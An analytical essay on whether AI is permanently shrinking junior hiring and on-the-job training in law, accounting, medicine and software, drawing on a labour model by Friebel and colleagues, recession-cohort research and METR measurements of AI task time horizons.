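Professional bodies could require beginners to get practice that employers no longer find worth paying for. Most of their rules on supervised practice predate capable AI agents, and the recent changes were made for other reasons.

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority stopped requiring a training contract in 2021. Candidates now need two years of qualifying work experience, which can include work as a paralegal, and must pass two central exams. The solicitor who signs off the experience confirms only that the candidate had the chance to develop the necessary skills. A trainee could therefore meet the experience requirement even if AI wrote most of her drafts. The second exam gives some protection, because it tests research, writing and drafting under supervision.

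Most American states license lawyers without requiring supervised practice after law school, so an associate's training depends almost entirely on her firm. Since 2024, however, Oregon has let law graduates qualify without the bar exam if they complete 675 hours of supervised legal work and submit a portfolio of it. This route gives graduates credit for real practice, but examiners will find it harder to judge from a portfolio than from an exam what a candidate can do alone.

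American accountancy has also shifted training towards the workplace. States have traditionally required five years' worth of university credit and one year of experience for a full licence. Since 2025 a growing number, starting with Ohio, have accepted a four-year degree with two years of experience, to ease a shortage of accountants. Firms therefore have to provide an extra year of training just as software takes over work such as matching payments to invoices, which trainees have long used to learn how a client's business runs.

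Medicine has the most demanding rules. A general surgeon in the United States has to log at least 850 major operations during residency, the several years of supervised hospital training after medical school. AI can draft a resident's notes and mark suspicious areas on a screen, but the resident still has to do the operations. The count doesn't show how much of the judgement was the trainee's, though. A trainee who did all her colonoscopies with AI marking the growths would log the same total as one who found them herself.

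Aviation regulators specify manoeuvres that pilots must practise by hand. A similar rule in medicine would require doctors to perform a minimum number of colonoscopies with the AI switched off, and one in accountancy would require each trainee to reconcile some accounts from the original documents.

### Why a licence may protect the ladder

Licensed professions have two reasons to change more slowly than software. Only a qualified person can take responsibility for certain work, such as signing an audit opinion or operating on a patient. And when audit partners and hospital consultants retire, the rules require their replacements to have completed certain training. IBM could rewrite its junior developers' jobs without outside permission, and another company could abolish such jobs just as easily.

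The protection has limits, because most of these rules set how long a beginner must practise, not how many posts there are. MinterEllison cut nearly a third of its graduate places even though law is a licensed profession. A firm can also leave the training to others and hire qualified lawyers. Mandatory supervision could even reduce the number of places, because a firm must pay for it whether or not the trainee has routine work to bill. American hospitals are better placed, because the government pays for much of residency training through Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. They therefore don't depend on recovering the cost from the surgeons they train.

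The intake figures only loosely fit the idea that licences slow the change. Planned training places at the British law firms fell by 1.7% in a year, while Burning Glass estimates that ads for entry-level software jobs in America have fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's release. The two figures measure different things, in different countries and over different periods.

Clifford Chance allows a fairer comparison, within one firm. Axios lists its job cuts among the signs that law firms are adjusting their headcounts to AI. According to Legal Cheek's *AI reportedly to blame* (2025), the firm planned to cut about 50 back-office roles in London and change 35 more, reportedly because of AI and lower demand for some business services. It had also moved work to Poland and India. It kept all 100 of its trainee places. This may be because future solicitors need a licence and support staff do not,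 but trainees also do work that clients pay for, which may have protected them just as well.

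## Will the change last?

A law firm deciding how many trainees to take for 2028 has to guess whether AI has reduced its need for beginners for a few years or permanently. If the fall in junior hiring is temporary, firms will recruit again once they run short of experienced staff. It could also be permanent, with firms reorganising around fewer juniors while experts stay in demand because they can direct AI. Or AI may soon do the senior work too, in which case the higher bar for beginners would not last.

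### How many juniors a firm needs

*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that the change is temporary. In its model, firms divide a fixed amount of work between seniors and juniors. Seniors are more productive, and new seniors come only from juniors who learn on the job.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100 seniors and 20 of them leave each year. One junior in five also leaves each year, and one in eight of those who stay qualifies as a senior. The industry then needs 200 juniors to replace the departing seniors, because 160 stay and 20 of those qualify. In general, the number of juniors needed per senior is the share of seniors who leave, divided by the share of remaining juniors who qualify times the share of juniors who stay. In this example, that is 0.2 / (0.125 × 0.8) = 2. The rates in one of Friebel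 and colleagues' simulations give 0.41 / (0.79 × 0.5), or about 1.04 juniors per senior.

This formula does not include how much work each person can do, so a tool that makes people more productive does not change the long-run ratio. If a senior does two units of work a year and a junior does one, the industry's workload is 400 units. If AI makes everyone 50% more productive, the industry will need 67 seniors and 133 juniors in the long run, which is still two juniors per senior.

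The transition is hard on beginners. In the first year, the industry still has its 100 seniors, who can now do 300 of the 400 units of work, leaving enough for only 67 juniors, down from 200. As seniors leave, the number of juniors rises to 93, then 109, and gradually to 133.

Even in this optimistic case, a third of the junior jobs do not return, because the workload is fixed. Friebel and colleagues also consider a version in which cheaper work attracts more customers and new firms open to serve them. If demand grows enough, junior hiring rises from the start, because the supply of senior workers cannot grow quickly. The payroll data for exposed occupations show no such rise in junior hiring.

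The model also lets firms dismiss people at no cost. In the example, 140 juniors remain from the year before, and the industry dismisses about half of them. American firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so the real adjustment is probably smaller and slower than in the model.

Some of the fall in junior hiring may be temporary for reasons unrelated to AI. *You’re (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau study, attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative job losses to monetary policy, which implies that this part should fade. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* says employers can fix the problem by redesigning hybrid work around training and mentoring.

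### The lost cohort

Junior hiring can also overshoot. The table shows Friebel and colleagues' simulation of a shock that makes seniors 73% more productive and juniors only 2%. Its numbers are calculated from the rates they give.

| Period | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 41 | 43 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 0.87 |
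| 4 | 28 | 31 | 1.10 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 | 1.04 |

In the first period, the seniors can do nearly all the work, so firms employ almost no juniors. By the second, many seniors have left and hardly anyone has qualified to replace them, so firms rush to hire beginners. Once enough of those beginners have qualified, junior hiring drops again.

Whether this happens depends on how much one extra senior reduces the supply of future ones. In the simulation, an extra senior has a 59% chance of staying into the next period but does the work of 2.4 juniors, who would together have produced 0.94 new seniors. A surplus of seniors in one period therefore becomes a shortage in the next. In the earlier example with yearly rates, an extra senior has an 80% chance of staying and displaces juniors who would have produced only 0.2 new seniors, so junior numbers recover smoothly. That example probably overstates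 how smooth the recovery would be, because it lets some juniors qualify after a single year. If everyone needs six years to qualify, firms that stop hiring won't face the full shortage until six years later, and will then need another six to fix it.

Friebel and colleagues don't say how long a period is. With 41% of seniors leaving in each one, the average senior stays for about 2.4 periods. If seniors stay for ten years on average, a period is about four years, roughly as long as the hiring gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has lasted.

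In the model, firms never hire extra juniors ahead of the shortage. Even when people promoted from within are more productive than outsiders, a junior's possible future value is less than what she costs now. However, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing junior staff with AI "the dumbest thing I’ve ever heard", because nobody would have learned anything ten years later.

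Friebel and colleagues call people who look for their first job during the freeze a "lost cohort". They get less work and so learn less, while those who arrive a few years later benefit from the shortage the freeze created. In a version of the model where seniors and juniors complement each other, the few juniors hired during a freeze are well rewarded because they qualify when seniors are scarce. The next group finds jobs easily but earns a smaller premium because it qualifies when seniors are plentiful.

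### Starting work in a bad year

Research on recessions suggests how long the effects of starting a career at a bad time can last. In *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (2010), the economist Lisa Kahn studied white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of unemployment when they graduated, they earned 6% to 7% less at first and about 2.5% less 15 years later.

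In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men recovered sooner. A typical recession cut their earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten, for a total of a little under half a year's pay. These men started at lower-paying employers and caught up by moving to better ones. Graduates from less advantaged backgrounds moved more slowly, and some never fully recovered.

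An AI hiring freeze could do more harm than a recession to those it hits. A graduate who takes a job at a weak accounting firm during a recession can move to a stronger one afterward, because she has been learning accountancy. Someone who spends four years outside the profession lacks comparable experience when hiring resumes, and employers can instead choose a new graduate whose knowledge is fresher and who has used current AI tools throughout her degree. But recessions reduce hiring almost everywhere, while the current gap is concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, so some of those shut out can start another career and may earn nearly as much over their lives.

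### Why the number of juniors might stay low

Friebel and colleagues find that one effect of AI, faster learning, would permanently lower the ratio of juniors to seniors. In the example, if AI helps juniors qualify twice as fast, so that one in four of those who stay qualifies each year, the industry needs only one junior per senior and settles at 133 of each. This is what Dan Priest of PwC means when he predicts that the "pyramid" of a traditional firm will become a "diamond", with fewer people at the bottom than in the middle.

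The number of junior posts falls by a third in this case, from 200 to 133, just as it did when AI made everyone 50% more productive. The two cases therefore can't be distinguished by junior headcount alone, but they are very different for beginners. When AI raises productivity, the industry hires 40 new juniors a year instead of 60, and a third of them eventually become seniors, as before. When AI speeds up learning, the industry hires 53, and half of them become seniors.

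The evidence doesn't clearly show that AI speeds up learning. Call-centre workers with an AI assistant improved faster, but people who got finished answers from AI often learned less. If AI slows learning, the industry would need more juniors per senior: 2.5 if one junior in ten qualified each year instead of one in eight.

Friebel and colleagues analysed American job ads from 2018 to 2025 to see which effect fits recent hiring. They counted ads asking for up to two years' experience as junior and those asking for six or more as senior. After 2022, more technology and finance firms posted no junior ads in a given quarter, or cut them to a fifth or less of their recent level. The ratio of junior to senior ads also fell in both sectors. They think this fall is more consistent with faster learning than with higher productivity.

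Advertised pay complicates this. In finance, the pay gap between seniors and juniors hardly changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25, as the basic model predicts when learning speeds up. In technology, the gap narrowed. In a version of the model where seniors and juniors complement each other, faster learning can narrow the gap, but so can an ordinary hiring freeze, when firms have more seniors than they need. The technology figures therefore fit a passing freeze about as well as a permanent change. In accounting, the hiring ratio barely moved and the pay gap widened, which is consistent with AI making seniors more productive.

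A stronger argument for permanence is that AI agents may be able to do everything a beginner would have done, a possibility the model leaves out. In the model, AI makes people more productive but never does a task alone, so firms that lose seniors always have to go back to hiring juniors. If agents can replace beginners, firms short of seniors have no junior work to cover the cost of training more, and the economy could get stuck in the low-learning state that Afrouzi and colleagues describe.

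A long hiring freeze may also be hard to tell from a permanent change. Suppose a profession loses 4% of its experienced members a year, mostly to retirement, and recruits nobody. After ten years, about two-thirds remain. If AI has made each of them 50% more productive by then, they can do about as much work as the whole group did at the start. The profession could go a decade before a shortage forced it to recruit, and by then most firms would have nobody left who remembers how to train people.

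### When AI reaches senior work

Both cases assume that the senior jobs will still exist. The main reason to doubt this is how quickly AI has moved on to longer tasks. METR, which ran the trials with experienced developers, measures this with a "time horizon". It times skilled professionals on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

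In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. If the 3.6-month doubling continued, they would reach a month of full-time work, 167 hours, around September 2027. METR's original trend, a doubling every six to seven months, pointed to 2030.

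AI companies expect the same progression in their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A trainee solicitor who started a two-year contract in September 2026 would still be in training then.

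If AI does reach senior work soon, beginners lose the prospect of a senior's salary. Friebel and colleagues point out that juniors accept low pay partly because of that prospect. If it looks doubtful, a firm has to pay them more from the start, at the same time as AI makes their work cheaper to replace. In Ide and Talamàs's theory, this loss is partly offset because AI that capable would also give beginners cheap expert help.

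### From task length to jobs

A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half the tasks that take people that long, so the figure doesn't mean that AI can do three or four days of a senior's work. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work people can hand over. Even if a more capable agent needs help half as often, its mistakes tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

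The tasks are also better defined than most professional work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR compares the horizon with what a new hire or freelancer could do, because neither knows the project's history. The horizon therefore reflects technical skill but leaves out much of what makes someone senior in a firm, such as knowing what a client will accept or why colleagues rejected an idea two years ago.

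The time horizon is similar for mathematics and software, but METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. No one has published a time horizon for auditing or for advising on a merger.

Statisticians have questioned the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 of the tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The results suggest that the trend is much more certain than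 the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible error in the completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

Measurements of real work give lower figures. In November, a second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked how the company's researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but at only a quarter of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

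Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with forecasts based on METR's chart. One forecast put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since researchers may delegate tasks that nobody could finish. Still, its size suggests that there is a big step from checkable tasks to ordinary work.

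AI does worst on the tasks that most resemble senior work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers train models largely by rewarding right answers, which is hard to do when it takes months to learn whether a decision was good. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may only delay AI from doing senior work.

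In the meantime, AI is likely to take over the longer, well-specified tasks that people do in their third to sixth years of work, such as building a feature from an agreed design. That would remove the middle of the career ladder as well as the bottom, and beginners would have to learn more before they could do anything an agent can't.

### Signs to look for

Junior hiring would be weak today in all three cases, so telling them apart will take other measurements and data from the next few years.

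| Measurement | The freeze is a phase | Firms need fewer juniors for good | AI takes over senior work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring in exposed jobs | recovers, perhaps sharply | stays low | stays low |
| Ads for people with three to six years' experience | rise as the lost cohort's absence begins to show | hold steady | fall |
| Senior pay relative to junior pay | rises during the shortage, then falls back | stays high if AI does the junior work | falls |
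| Agents' success on open-ended work at real firms | improves slowly | improves slowly | improves fast |

The second measurement should give the earliest answer. Someone who would normally have started in 2023 would now have about three years' experience. If firms need people with that experience, they should begin to run short of them between about 2027 and 2029 and bid up their pay. So far the software figures suggest the opposite, since the share of technology ads that ask for two to four years' experience fell between 2022 and 2025. Those ads are too early to settle the question, but the same result in 2029 would be strong evidence that the change isn't temporary.

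The ratio of juniors to seniors, which gets the most attention, is a poor guide on its own. It would fall during a temporary hiring freeze and stay low if juniors learned faster. It could also hold steady while AI took over both junior and senior jobs. Researchers would need to track the number of people in each group and how long juniors take to be promoted. If juniors are promoted sooner and do as well as their predecessors on work without AI, faster learning probably explains the smaller junior group. If they do worse, firms are promoting people early because they have run out of better candidates.
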